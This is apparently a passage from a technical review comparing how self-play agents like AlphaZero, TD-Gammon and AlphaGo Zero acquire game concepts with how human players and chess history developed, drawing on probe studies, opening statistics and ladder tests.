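To test whether the game itself fixes the order of learning, researchers could choose the list of concepts in advance, leave out those that every learner acquires very early or very late, and compare the order in which humans and self-play agents learn the rest. If the game does fix the order, the two should still match. If the match came only from the extremes, it will disappear, as it did for the images and the hidden rules.

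Researchers could also keep the game the same and change the learner. If AlphaZero learns a concept late because of its search, a different search budget should change the concept's place in the order. If the game is responsible, the concept should stay where it is. McGrath and colleagues repeated their concept probes on a second training run and found very similar results, but that run used the same kind of learner. They also warn that the timing of AlphaZero's progress depends on training settings, such as how often the latest network starts generating the self-play games. They studied only the settings that produced the strongest program, so their results can't show whether the order would hold under other settings. Both explanations can also be right, each for different pairs of concepts.

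The views also differ on whether the order of learning limits what a learner ends up knowing. If later skills depend on earlier ones, a learner that misses a step should have a lasting gap. Studies of learning from fixed data give little support for this. The one-layer and two-layer networks of Saxe and colleagues reach the same knowledge in different orders. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the same images first, but AlexNet finished with an error rate of 45% and ResNet-50 with 24%. Order could matter more in self-play, where an agent's current skill determines which positions it trains on next. If an agent never learns to exploit a certain mistake, its copies may make that mistake without being punished, and nothing in the training games will then correct it.

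## Which concepts chess and backgammon programs learn first

The best evidence that a self-play agent learns in roughly the order an individual person does comes from chess. AlphaZero's evaluations began to depend on material, the total worth of each side's pieces, before they depended much on king safety or on how freely the pieces could move. A chess teacher would recognise that order. The evidence is weaker for finer distinctions, including the popular claim that tactics come before positional play.

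### Probing the chess network

McGrath and colleagues ran linear probes on all 20 layers of the chess network, at checkpoints saved over a million training steps. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that made each probe rely on a small part of a layer's activity.

The probes' accuracy in predicting Stockfish 8's total score for a position, which combines all the engine's separate judgements, follows a typical pattern. It is very low early in training, begins to climb after 16,000 steps, exceeds an r² of 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000 and levels off at about 128,000. Accuracy for many other concepts begins to rise at around 32,000 steps, including whether the opponent threatens mate in one move. Probes predict this threat better from later layers than from earlier ones, which suggests that the network looks a move ahead without help from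 the search.

Probe accuracy rises at about the same time for so many concepts that the probes show little about which came first. They can't date some concepts at all. A probe can count a side's pieces from the raw input, before the network has learned anything, and the number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its bishop never becomes easy to predict.

### Material before king safety

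A second method gives a clearer order. McGrath and colleagues took the network's value output, v, at each checkpoint and tried to predict it from human concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Each c is a position's score on one concept, each w is the weight of that concept, and b is a constant. The tanh function maps the total to a value between −1 and 1, the same range as v. A concept with a large weight helps predict how the network evaluates positions.

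The first model predicted value from piece counts alone. If the constant term b is zero and a pawn has a weight of 0.1, being a pawn ahead predicts a value of about 0.10, and being a rook ahead, with five times the weight, predicts about 0.46. The actual weights changed during training, and by 128,000 steps they were close to the textbook values: three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

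McGrath and colleagues then used six of Stockfish's broader scores, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. They published this analysis in 2021 and revised it for the journal version of 2022, where McGrath and colleagues averaged over three training runs and tested when each weight first differed significantly from zero. The two versions give different dates:

| Concept | What it measures | Enters the evaluation (2021) | Enters the evaluation (2022) |
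|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Total worth of the pieces | 16,000 steps | 2,000 steps |
| King safety | Attackers near the king, and its shelter | 32,000 steps | After 8,000, with a large rise from 32,000 |
| Threats | Undefended pieces and possible attacks on them | 32,000 steps | After 8,000, with a large rise from 32,000 |
| Mobility | Squares the pieces attack | 32,000 steps | After 8,000, with a large rise from 32,000 |
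| Space | Safe central squares on a side's own half | Late, with a low weight | 2,000 steps |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops | Negligible throughout | Briefly at 32,000, then near zero |

Material comes first in both versions, and king safety, threats and mobility come later. Space moves from last place to joint first. The different criteria may explain part of this change, since a weight can differ detectably from zero long before it has much effect on the evaluation. Overlap between the concepts could also matter, because a side with more space usually has more mobile pieces, and the regression can attribute the same advantage to either concept.

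In the revised version, therefore, the network still learns material before three other concepts, but the order of those three is unclear. If the four came in random order, material would be first a quarter of the time. Even material's lead over mobility is somewhat unclear, because McGrath and colleagues write elsewhere in both versions that the network gradually took mobility into account between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, when it did most of its learning about material.

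The order does not seem to be an accident of one training run. Probes of the second run gave similar results, and material also came first when the 2022 analysis combined three runs.

### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik independently compared games between checkpoints and found the same broad sequence. He thought the 16,000-step version lost games because its crude piece values led it into bad exchanges. The 32,000-step version valued material soundly and won all 100 games against it.

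The main difference between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, in his view, was king safety in positions where the two sides had different kinds of advantage. The 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. It won one game, drew 20 and lost 79. By 128,000 steps, the program was much better at judging which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted the pieces that the 64,000-step version sacrificed, survived the attack and won with the extra material. McGrath and colleagues report that it won 52 games against the 64,000-step version, lost eight and drew 20, which leaves 20 of the 100 games unaccounted for.

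Observers of a game mostly see the weaknesses that decide it. If one side keeps losing pieces in bad exchanges, they learn little about whether it could have played a quiet endgame well. Kramnik also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger than its predecessor in every respect, so king safety was the most visible of several improvements.

### Whether tactics come before positional play

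Kramnik had the impression that AlphaZero acquired tactical skills before positional ones. To test this, he chose ten opening lines that lead to sharp, tactical games, such as the Najdorf Sicilian and the King's Indian Defence, and ten that lead to quieter, positional games, such as the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. All 20 are balanced according to opening theory. McGrath and colleagues had the checkpoints play 100 games from each line at about a second per move, with each version playing both colours. The results below are for the later version.

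| Checkpoints | Openings | Won | Drawn | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

In both comparisons, the program gained more Elo points in the tactical openings than in the positional ones, but only by 22 and 29 points. Elo gains depend on the average score, with a draw counting as half a win. In the first comparison, the later version scored 89.1% in tactical openings and 87.7% in positional ones. With 1,000 games in each set, the standard error of that 1.4-point gap is about 1.1 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The second gap, 3.6 points with a standard error of about 1.4, would be harder to attribute to chance if the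 games were independent, but each set contained only ten openings, and games from the same opening tend to be similar.

Draws are a bigger problem, because quiet openings lead to more of them. Draws pull the stronger side's score towards 50%, which lowers its Elo gain even if it understands the positions much better. Among decisive games, the comparison reverses, and the positional openings show the larger gain. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the later version won about four games for each loss in the tactical openings and about ten for each loss in the positional ones. In the earlier pairing, the ratios were about 20 and 64. These ratios are not a fair measure of skill either, since they ignore draws, but a real lead for tactics should not depend so heavily on how draws are counted.

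The test also measures improvement within a period, not when a skill first appeared. If the program had learned tactics first and positional play afterwards, positional skill should at some point have improved faster than tactical skill, but it did not in either period. An opening's reputation is also only a rough guide to the skills a game requires, because a game that opens quietly can still end in a tactical blunder. McGrath and colleagues call the results circumstantial evidence that tactical skill may come earlier or grow faster, and the test is not in the main text of the 2022 version.

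The proposed explanation is that the search deepens as the policy improves, and rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If a position has 30 legal moves and the policy rates them all equally, looking ahead two moves, one by each side, produces 900 continuations, more than the 800 simulations in a search. If the policy narrows each choice to three moves, looking ahead six moves produces only 729. A shallow search can find a capture that wins a piece at once, but it will miss the benefits of a better pawn structure if they take 20 moves to appear.

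This is a plausible reason for tactics to come first, but the value regression doesn't clearly show that order. In the 2022 analysis, space, a positional concept, entered the evaluation before threats, which are largely tactical. The search may have handled immediate threats while the value output learned slower features. If so, the network and the complete program could have acquired positional and tactical skill in different orders.

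### How human beginners learn chess

Material also comes early in chess lessons. The Steps Method, a six-step course that Rob Brunia and Cor van Wijgerden developed for children, begins with the rules and easy checkmates. New In Chess' *Learning Chess Workbook Step 2* then introduces attacking techniques, ways to win material, and the first principles of tactics and positional play. Many schools and clubs in the Netherlands, Germany and neighbouring countries use the course.

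The course's emphasis on winning material fits AlphaZero's early progress. The course gives less support to a strict sequence from tactics to positional play, since it introduces both in the same step. Its order is also designed for teaching, and children might not follow it by themselves. A teacher can tell a pupil to put rooks on open files long before the pupil can work out why this helps, whereas AlphaZero had to learn such advantages from the results of its own games.

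Studies of skill could provide better evidence, because they measure what players do. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by van Opheusden and colleagues that people plan further ahead as they become more expert. If positional play requires long plans, people and AlphaZero might both learn it late for that reason. But planning depth alone doesn't establish the order in which beginners come to understand king safety, mobility and space. To compare that order properly with a program's, researchers would need to test the same beginners repeatedly on these concepts and record what their teachers had covered.

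### TD-Gammon's first strategies

Backgammon is an older example, from a program with a much simpler way of choosing moves. Two players roll dice and race their 15 checkers around the board in opposite directions, and the first to remove them all wins. A player can hit an opponent's lone checker, called a blot, and send it back to the start. Two or more of a player's checkers on the same space make a "point", where the opponent cannot land.

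TD-Gammon's network estimated the chances of each possible result from a position. In the original version, the program scored the position after every legal move and played the best one, without searching further. It learned by comparing successive estimates, a method called temporal difference learning. Tesauro (1992), in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives the change in the network's weights after each move as

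Δw = α(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇Pₖ

Pₜ is the estimate at move t, and α sets the size of the correction. The gradient ∇Pₖ measures how each weight affects the estimate for an earlier position k, and the sum runs over all positions up to t. Tesauro set λ to 0.7, so the correction for the position three moves back was multiplied by 0.7³, or about 0.34. At the end of a game, the actual result replaced the next estimate. If a player's estimated winning chances suddenly rose after the player hit a blot, the program would also raise its estimates for the positions that led up to the hit.

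*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that backgammon networks learned in their first few thousand games to hit blots, avoid leaving their own blots exposed, make new points and remove as many checkers as possible at the end. More sophisticated ideas took several tens of thousands of games. This evidence comes from networks whose only input was the number of checkers on each space. Later versions, which played at master level, also had features that Tesauro designed using expert knowledge.

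Tesauro noticed that a linear function could express all the concepts learned early. Such a function gives each feature a fixed value and adds the values up, so a blot on a certain space always lowers the total by the same amount. The concepts learned later depended on context. For example, the 7 point, a space just outside a player's home area, is valuable early in the game because it blocks the opponent and gives the player's other checkers somewhere to land. Once those checkers are home, holding it becomes a liability, and a linear function cannot represent this change.

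AlphaZero's early use of material fits the same pattern, since adding up piece values is also linear, whereas king safety depends on how attackers, defenders and pawns combine. Both programs may have started with simple sums because neural networks often learn linear relationships first, as Tesauro says they do in many other tasks. Human beginners might also start there, but because a rule such as "a rook is worth five pawns" is easy to teach and remember.

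Tesauro judged that the early linear strategy was already better than typical beginner play, but he did not record when beginners learned each idea. The networks' skills also did not fit a simple progression from easy to hard. In the 1992 experiments, they played well early in the game, when the two sides could still hit and block each other, but rather poorly in the final race. Racing is considerably easier because the players can no longer interfere with each other, and at the very end the simple rule of removing as many checkers as possible is nearly always right. The full-game networks chose the expert's move in about 65% of racing test positions, substantially less often than networks trained only on races.

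Tesauro concluded that the way the network represented the board mattered more than how close a position was to the end of the game. Late positions should have been easier to learn because they are closer to the final result, so this is evidence that a game's structure does not fix the order of learning by itself.

The same networks preferred running and tactical play, while networks that learned from a human expert's moves preferred slower, blocking strategies. These self-play networks didn't search, so AlphaZero's search depth cannot explain their tactical preference. The preference was also more than a beginner's phase. TD-Gammon liked to split its two rearmost checkers after certain opening rolls, when experts usually placed a single checker on a valuable but exposed space. After Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published the program's analysis in 1992, top players tried the split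 and almost all eventually adopted it.

### Missing and unused concepts

McGrath and colleagues found that accuracy for many chess concepts rose quickly through the network's early layers and then levelled off, typically by the tenth of 20 layers. The list of human concepts mostly doesn't describe what the later layers do. The researchers also used an automatic method to split the network's activity into recurring patterns, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

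*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, which suggests that some of the concepts missing from Stockfish's list are new to people. If AlphaZero learned such concepts early, its full order of learning could look much less human than the order in which it learned the concepts on the list.

Probes can also find concepts that have little effect on the evaluation. For example, they detected imbalance in AlphaZero's early layers, but it made almost no difference to the value output. The value regression is therefore better evidence than probes alone, although it shows only correlation and covers the evaluation, not the choice of moves.

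*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can represent chess concepts accurately and still choose poor moves. The researchers studied Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a chosen rating, in positions where it blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy hardly changed with the setting. Yet the network chose the best move only 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% at 1800–1999. Retraining only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into moves, raised the figure for the lowest ratings to 82.8%, so most of the information needed for the better moves was already present in that activity.

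Maia-2's results show that probes alone could miss a large change in how well a network plays. They don't show that AlphaZero's early checkpoints had similar unused knowledge, because Maia-2 learned from human games at many levels and its skill settings are not stages of training.

A more direct test is to change a concept inside the network and see whether the network's moves change. Jiao and colleagues strengthened features related to the relevant concepts in Maia-2, which raised its success at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%, while strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%. McGrath and colleagues explain why such tests are difficult to interpret in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from an attacking rook, removing the possibility of capturing the queen can put the king in check. An experimenter who changed only whether the queen can be captured might create a combination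 inside the network that no real position contains.

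## Chess openings in self-play and in five centuries of human games

Openings allow the most direct comparison between self-play and the history of chess, because databases record the moves humans played over five centuries and training checkpoints show which moves the program favored at each stage. McGrath and colleagues compared the two and concluded that AlphaZero does not repeat human history. Human players gradually adopted a wider range of first moves, while AlphaZero began by trying all of them and then narrowed its choice.

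### How varied the first moves are

White has 20 legal first moves, because each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares and each of the two knights can jump to two squares. Masters mostly use four of these moves: advancing the king's pawn (1.e4 in chess notation), the queen's pawn (1.d4) or the queen's bishop's pawn (1.c4) two squares, or moving the king's knight to f3 (1.Nf3).

Entropy measures how evenly a player, or a group of players, spreads its choices. If pᵢ is the probability of move i, the entropy in bits is

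H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A player who always opens with the same move has an entropy of 0, and one who chooses evenly between two moves has an entropy of 1. AlphaZero's untrained network gives all 20 moves about the same probability, so

H = −20 × (1/20) × log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits

This is the highest possible entropy for 20 moves. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally likely moves, which is easier to picture.

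| Whose first moves | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |
| Human players, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human players, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero narrowed its choice of openings largely in a short period of training. McGrath and colleagues found that its policy stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 steps, after which 1.e4 and 1.d4 rose together within about 30,000 steps. The combined probability of four standard replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. These changes came after the network had learned most of what it knew about material. The researchers suggest that a good opening brings a tangible advantage only once the network understands enough about the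 value of the pieces.

Human players took much longer and adopted the main moves one after another. In *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026*, Olson (2026) counted first moves in 1.2 million tournament games. In the 1860s, 93% of games opened with 1.e4. By the 1940s, 1.e4 and 1.d4 each had about 42%. Since the 1970s, the shares have stayed near 43% for 1.e4, 37% for 1.d4, 11% for 1.Nf3 and 7% for 1.c4. First moves therefore diversified mostly over about 80 years rather than steadily over five centuries.

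Self-play and human games have many openings in common. Silver and colleagues examined the 12 openings played more than 100,000 times each in an online database of human games, and found that AlphaZero discovered all of them and played them frequently during training. This overlap does not establish that AlphaZero discovered them in the same order as humans.

### Why the trends run in opposite directions

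The starting points almost guarantee the opposite trends, because AlphaZero's entropy began at the maximum and could only fall, while human entropy began near zero and could do little but rise. Any learner that starts with random moves and comes to prefer good ones will narrow its choices, even if it learns every chess concept in the human order. The entropy figures therefore show that AlphaZero did not literally repeat the history of human openings, but they provide little evidence about the order in which it came to understand the game.

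AlphaZero initially chose its first moves uniformly because its weights were random. Human players seem to have started from a shared convention of opening with 1.e4, and they kept to it although they knew of alternatives. A Latin manual from around 1500 covers 12 openings, of which eight begin with 1.e4, two with 1.d4, one with 1.c4 and one with 1.f4. Their entropy is about 1.4 bits, four times that of the surviving games from before 1800. Manuals are written to cover the possibilities, so this variety shows which first moves were known, not how often people played them.

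*Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) describes how such conventions persist and change. Players of the Romantic period valued winning with style and rarely opened with the queen's pawn, and some thought it ungentlemanly to decline a piece their opponent offered. Players also copy champions, and popular moves are a natural default because more analysis of them has been published.

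Lappo and colleagues built a statistical model of this copying. In its simplest form, players choose a move by sampling from the previous year's games. If 60 of last year's 100 games from a position continued with a certain move, its expected share this year is 60%, though chance alone would typically shift the actual share by about seven percentage points in another 100 games. They compared the model with 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019. In some positions, players chose rare moves more often than simple copying would predict, perhaps to surprise opponents. In others, the changes were compatible with players imitating elite grandmasters or choosing moves with good results. Because AlphaZero learned through self-play, it had no champions to imitate or opponents' preparation to avoid.

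McGrath and colleagues say the cause of the difference is unclear. They suggest it could reflect something fundamental about people and neural networks, or it could come from the data, since the human records cover the collective knowledge of fairly expert players while AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner. To match AlphaZero's first 25,000 steps, databases would need games between people who had just learned the rules and had never seen anyone else play, and they contain none. Such people might also try many first moves and then settle on a few. If so, individual players would narrow their choices as they learned, even though the range of openings played by the whole community grew.

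The human figure of 1.87 bits mixes variety within players with variety between them, whereas each AlphaZero figure describes a single network. If 43% of players always opened with 1.e4, 37% always with 1.d4, and so on, the community would have an entropy of almost 2 bits, but each player would have an entropy of 0. Real masters are less rigid than this. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which built chess-playing language models from the games of individual grandmasters, found that elite players use several good openings.

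### The Berlin Defence and the split between runs

The difference between one learner and a community is especially clear in the Ruy Lopez, where White's bishop puts pressure on a black knight. Black's traditional reply, 3...a6, attacks the bishop with a pawn. In the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6, Black instead brings out the other knight and attacks White's king pawn.

In one training run, AlphaZero adopted the Berlin Defence after around 100,000 steps, a tenth of the way through training and soon after it had learned the basic concepts. By the usual account, elite human players came to value the opening much later in their own history.

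The human date is less clear than this suggests. Johannes Zukertort played the Berlin eight times against Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886, in the first official world championship match. Players later considered it passive, and it was rare at the top level for most of the twentieth century. Kramnik then played it four times against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 title match and drew all four games. The Berlin's date therefore depends on whether we count its first serious use, in the nineteenth century, or its present reputation, which dates from the twenty-first. Human players knew the move long before its revival, but they still had to find reliable ways for Black to defend the positions that follow. We can't tell from AlphaZero's policy how well the network understood those positions when it began to prefer the move.

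The early adoption also depends on the training run. The table shows the probabilities that the networks from McGrath and colleagues' four runs assigned to the two replies after a million steps, with the average in the last row.

| Training run | Berlin (3...Nf6) | Traditional reply (3...a6) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |
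| Average | 48.7% | 45.4% |

Two of the four runs ended with a strong preference for the Berlin and two with an equally strong preference for the traditional move, so the average hides the fact that each network had a clear preference. If a researcher dates the Berlin by when it becomes the favourite reply, only half of the runs provide a date.

McGrath and colleagues take the split as support for the human view that neither reply is clearly better. The training loop probably turns a small early lead into a strong preference, because the search gives more visits to moves the policy already favours. Human players can also settle on one of two good moves, but they do so by copying one another, and a single famous match can change their choice.

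Chance can easily produce a ranking among openings of similar strength. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) analysed 17,400 games that the chess program Stockfish played against itself at three strength settings. Each opening fixed either White's first move or Black's reply to 1.e4, and Stockfish played 290 games with it at each setting. Rankings based on a few hundred games were unstable. The first move 1.d3 appeared weak, but new games did not confirm the weakness. With 290 games, the standard error of an opening's score is roughly two to three percentage points, which could be larger than the real difference between two good openings. AlphaZero trains on far more games, but separate runs still favour different moves, so its choice between near-equal moves is poor evidence about any natural order of learning.

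### What the game records can support

The human figure for 1400 to 1800, an entropy of 0.33 bits, comes from only 135 games, all that McGrath and colleagues had for the period. The entropy would be 0.33 bits if about 94% of games opened with 1.e4 and the other eight games all opened with one other move. Even if 16 games had opened with that other move, the entropy would be only about 0.5 bits, still far below the modern 1.87.

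A more serious problem is that the early records show only what writers thought worth preserving, and ordinary players may have opened quite differently. The earliest game, from Valencia in 1475, comes from an allegorical poem. Gioachino Greco, an Italian master of the 1620s, left a set of games against unnamed opponents that he may well have composed as lessons. The evidence improves in the nineteenth century, and Olson's much larger collection confirms both the early dominance of 1.e4 and its decline.

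The type of player in the records also changes. For the twentieth century, McGrath and colleagues used about 10,000 games per decade. They chose games from before 1970 at random, excluding those shorter than 20 moves, and took later games from the highest-rated players. A change in the sample could therefore be mistaken for a change in how people played. Some measures of variety also depend on the number of games recorded. In *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* (2014), Olson counted fewer than 100 different openings after two moves by each side in 1850 and more than 1,000 in 2014, but warned that the increase might simply reflect the larger number of recorded games. Entropy is less affected, because very rare moves add little to it.

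The AlphaZero figures have a different weakness. They come from the raw network's move probabilities, while the human figures come from moves people played. The network also learned from games with deliberate randomness, including noise given a 25% weight in the move probabilities at the start of each search.

The modern first-move shares in Olson's data give an entropy of about 1.87 bits if the remaining 2% is spread evenly over the other 16 moves. As a rough estimate, replacing a quarter of that distribution with uniform noise would raise the entropy to about 2.96 bits, which is within the range of the three AlphaZero runs. The real effect must be smaller, since the search soon stops visiting moves that turn out badly. But noise could still account for a good part of the gap between the trained program and modern masters, so the gap doesn't show that AlphaZero rated more first moves as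 good.

For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's marked preference for 1.d4 late in training. The parallel with human play is limited. In the 1930s, 1.d4 reached about 52% of master games and 1.e4 fell to 33%, but human players later returned to 1.e4, and AlphaZero had found both moves at about the same time.

### From attacking to positional play

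When Réti and Euwe compared a player's growth with the history of chess, they meant more than first moves. In the usual account, Romantic attackers gave way to the positional play of Steinitz and the Classical school, and in the 1920s the Hypermodern school taught players to let the opponent occupy the centre with pawns and then attack those pawns from a distance. Nobody appears to have compared this whole sequence with the development of a self-play agent. McGrath and colleagues describe their comparison as narrow and leave out human progress in the middlegame and endgame. Their test of tactical and positional openings compared the program's checkpoints with one another, not with players from different periods.

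Some of Kramnik's observations suggest a parallel with human chess history. The 128,000-step version's wins when its predecessor sacrificed material look a little like a later generation's defenders beating Romantic attackers. But even earlier in training, the program was losing games through bad exchanges, and the usual history of chess has no period in which leading masters misjudged the basic value of the pieces.

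First-move statistics can't settle whether self-play agents learn in the order humans do. The Classical school changed how masters played but kept 1.e4 as the default, so this famous change of style would barely affect the entropy of first moves. Later moves are more informative about the Hypermodern school. Black's reply 1...Nf6, which delays occupying the centre with a pawn, appeared in under 3% of games that began with 1.d4 in the 1900s and in more than half by the 1920s.

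Masters' opening preferences haven't always moved in one direction. Among games that began 1.e4, the share in which Black replied 1...e5 fell from about 85% in the 1860s to barely a fifth in the 1990s, then rose to almost 40% by the 2020s as computer analysis restored confidence in defences such as the Berlin. A list that gives each opening a single date can't show this decline and recovery.

A better test would apply the same measures of style to human games from each decade and self-play games from each checkpoint. One measure could be how often a player gives up material without quickly winning it back. Researchers would have to separate sacrifices from blunders, or the weakest checkpoints would appear the most Romantic. They would also need to agree on when each style prevailed among humans. Lappo and colleagues place the Romantic style in the eighteenth century, while Olson associates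 it with Adolf Anderssen and Paul Morphy, who played in the mid-nineteenth century.

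## Why AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late

The clearest reported mismatch between the order in which self-play agents and individual people learn is in Go. People learn ladders near the start, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, even though its early games looked much like a human beginner's. Both play by the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain the difference.

### Capture, liberties and ladders

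Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a board with 19 lines in each direction. Stones never move. A stone's liberties are the empty points horizontally or vertically next to it. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the group and remove it from the board. A group with only one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

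A ladder is a chase in which every attacking move puts the same group in atari. In the example below, letters mark the columns, skipping I, and numbers mark the rows from the bottom. White has a stone at E5, and Black has stones at D5, D6 and E4. The white stone has two liberties, F5 and E6.

1. Black plays F5, which leaves White one liberty, E6.
2. White extends to E6. The two white stones now have liberties at E7 and F6.
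3. Black plays E7, which leaves only F6.
4. White extends to F6 and again has two liberties, F7 and G6.
5. Black plays G6, White extends to F7, Black plays F8, White extends to G7, and Black plays H7.

The board now looks like this, with X for Black and O for White:

```
    C D E F G H J
 9  . . . . . . .
 8  . . . X . . .
 7  . . X O O X .
 6  . X O O X . .
 5  . X O X . . .
 4  . . X . . . .   
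```

White's only liberty is G8. If White keeps extending, the ladder runs diagonally to the top right corner, where White's last move, S19, still leaves it with only one liberty. Black then plays T19 and captures 28 stones. The ladder takes 55 moves, 28 by Black and 27 by White.

Now suppose White already had a stone at M12. The chase begins the same way, but when White extends to L12, the group joins the stone at M12 and has three liberties. Black can fill only one of them, so White is no longer in atari. White also threatens to play J12, which would put two separate black stones in atari. Players call the stone at M12 a ladder breaker. Black should not have started this ladder, but the position around E5 doesn't show that.

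### From greedy capture to whole-board play

Silver and colleagues illustrate AlphaGo Zero's progress with three games it played against itself. At 3 hours, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, much as a human beginner does. If it played at an even pace, it had completed about 200,000 games by then. At 19 hours, its play showed the fundamentals of life-and-death, territory and influence (the effect stones have on the open areas around them). The game at 70 hours was balanced, with several battles and a complicated ko fight, and White won by half a point.

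The program's corner play also became more like that of professionals. At 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is common in professional games. Later, a variation that professionals hadn't known became more frequent.

Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders much later than the other basics. They don't say when this happened or how they judged that the program understood ladders. We therefore can't tell whether it was before or after 36 hours of training, when AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Their account of the earlier stages is also based on only one sample game per stage, which they chose and described themselves.

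### The ELF OpenGo ladder test

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian and colleagues tracked how their program played ladders during training more systematically. They collected 100 games with ladders from a server where Go programs play each other, took the decisive position from each, and rotated and reflected it to get eight versions. They then measured how often the program chose a mistaken move as training went on.

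Training lasted 1.5 million steps. The researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, by a factor of ten after 500,000 steps and again after a million. Ladder play fluctuated a great deal, generally improving while the learning rate stayed fixed, getting worse after a cut, and then recovering. The program still made ladder mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally helped but didn't eliminate them.

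The network's agreement with professional players' moves levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 steps, long before its ladder play settled down.

The setbacks might mean that the network had memorised many particular ladders instead of learning a general method, as Tian and colleagues suspect. But the program's overall strength also varied considerably during training, so ladders may not have been unusual. The test positions were also difficult, and a person who learned ladders in a first lesson might get many of them wrong too.

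An earlier version of the program won all 20 games against four leading professionals despite weaknesses with ladders. Its estimated chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly in these games, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage.

### Whether distant stones are out of reach

One possible explanation is that AlphaGo Zero's network is convolutional. Each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its eight neighbours. This works well for local shapes, but a ladder can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. If this is the main cause, other patterns that span the board should also be hard to learn, and networks with better connections between distant points should learn them more easily.

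Distance alone can't be the obstacle, though. AlphaGo Zero's first network had about 41 layers, with an initial layer followed by 20 blocks of two layers of 3-by-3 filters each. Information can move one point per layer in any direction, including diagonally. Opposite corners of the board are 18 steps apart, so 18 layers are enough to connect them, and the network had more than twice that.

Tests of Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, support this conclusion. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, an amateur writing as xela tested seven Leela Zero networks on one working ladder and one broken ladder, with 2,000 simulations per test. The nearest breaker in the broken ladder was 12 points from where the ladder started. The reach in the table is calculated as it was for AlphaGo Zero.

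| Network | Blocks | Reach in points | Working ladder | Broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 11 | Wrong | Right |
| 57 | 5 | 11 | Right | Right |
| 91 | 6 | 13 | Right | Right |
| 116 | 10 | 21 | Right | Wrong |
| 157 | 15 | 31 | Right | Wrong |
| 173 | 20 | 41 | Right | Wrong |
| 258 | 40 | 81 | Right | Right |

The three networks that misjudged the broken ladder had more than enough reach. According to xela, they looked a few steps ahead, judged the ladder too soon and stopped. The 40-block network got it right without looking ahead. Later networks had also trained on more games, so size may not be the only reason for the improvement. Two positions are also a small sample.

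Network 45 also roughly indicates how late Leela Zero learned ladders. It had trained on about 1.5 million games and, by xela's estimate, could challenge strong amateurs, but it couldn't carry out a working ladder.

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du looked inside a 40-block Leela Zero network to find out how it recognises ladder breakers. Du compared 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a breaker was present. Without search, the network gave the ladder move an average probability of about 40% when there was no breaker and 3% when there was one.

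Du then copied parts of the network's internal activity from the positions with a breaker into the positions without one. The network keeps 256 sets of values for the board, called channels. Copying a single channel in just the first five blocks produced 80% of the breaker's effect. The signal formed almost as soon as information from the breaker could arrive. A trained convolutional network can therefore detect distant breakers quickly, but this doesn't explain why training takes so long to produce the ability.

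### Why training is slow to produce the skill

Ladders may be difficult to learn in small steps. In *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), a computer Go mailing list discussion, one contributor contrasted them with life-and-death, where a learner can start with simple cases and move on to harder ones. A partial understanding of ladders is much less useful, because moving one distant stone by one point can reverse the result. This explanation predicts a long period of unreliable play, which is what Tian and colleagues found. But short ladders near the edge end after a few moves, so easy cases exist. The difficulty may be that a network that has learned short ladders must still learn to carry the same information further.

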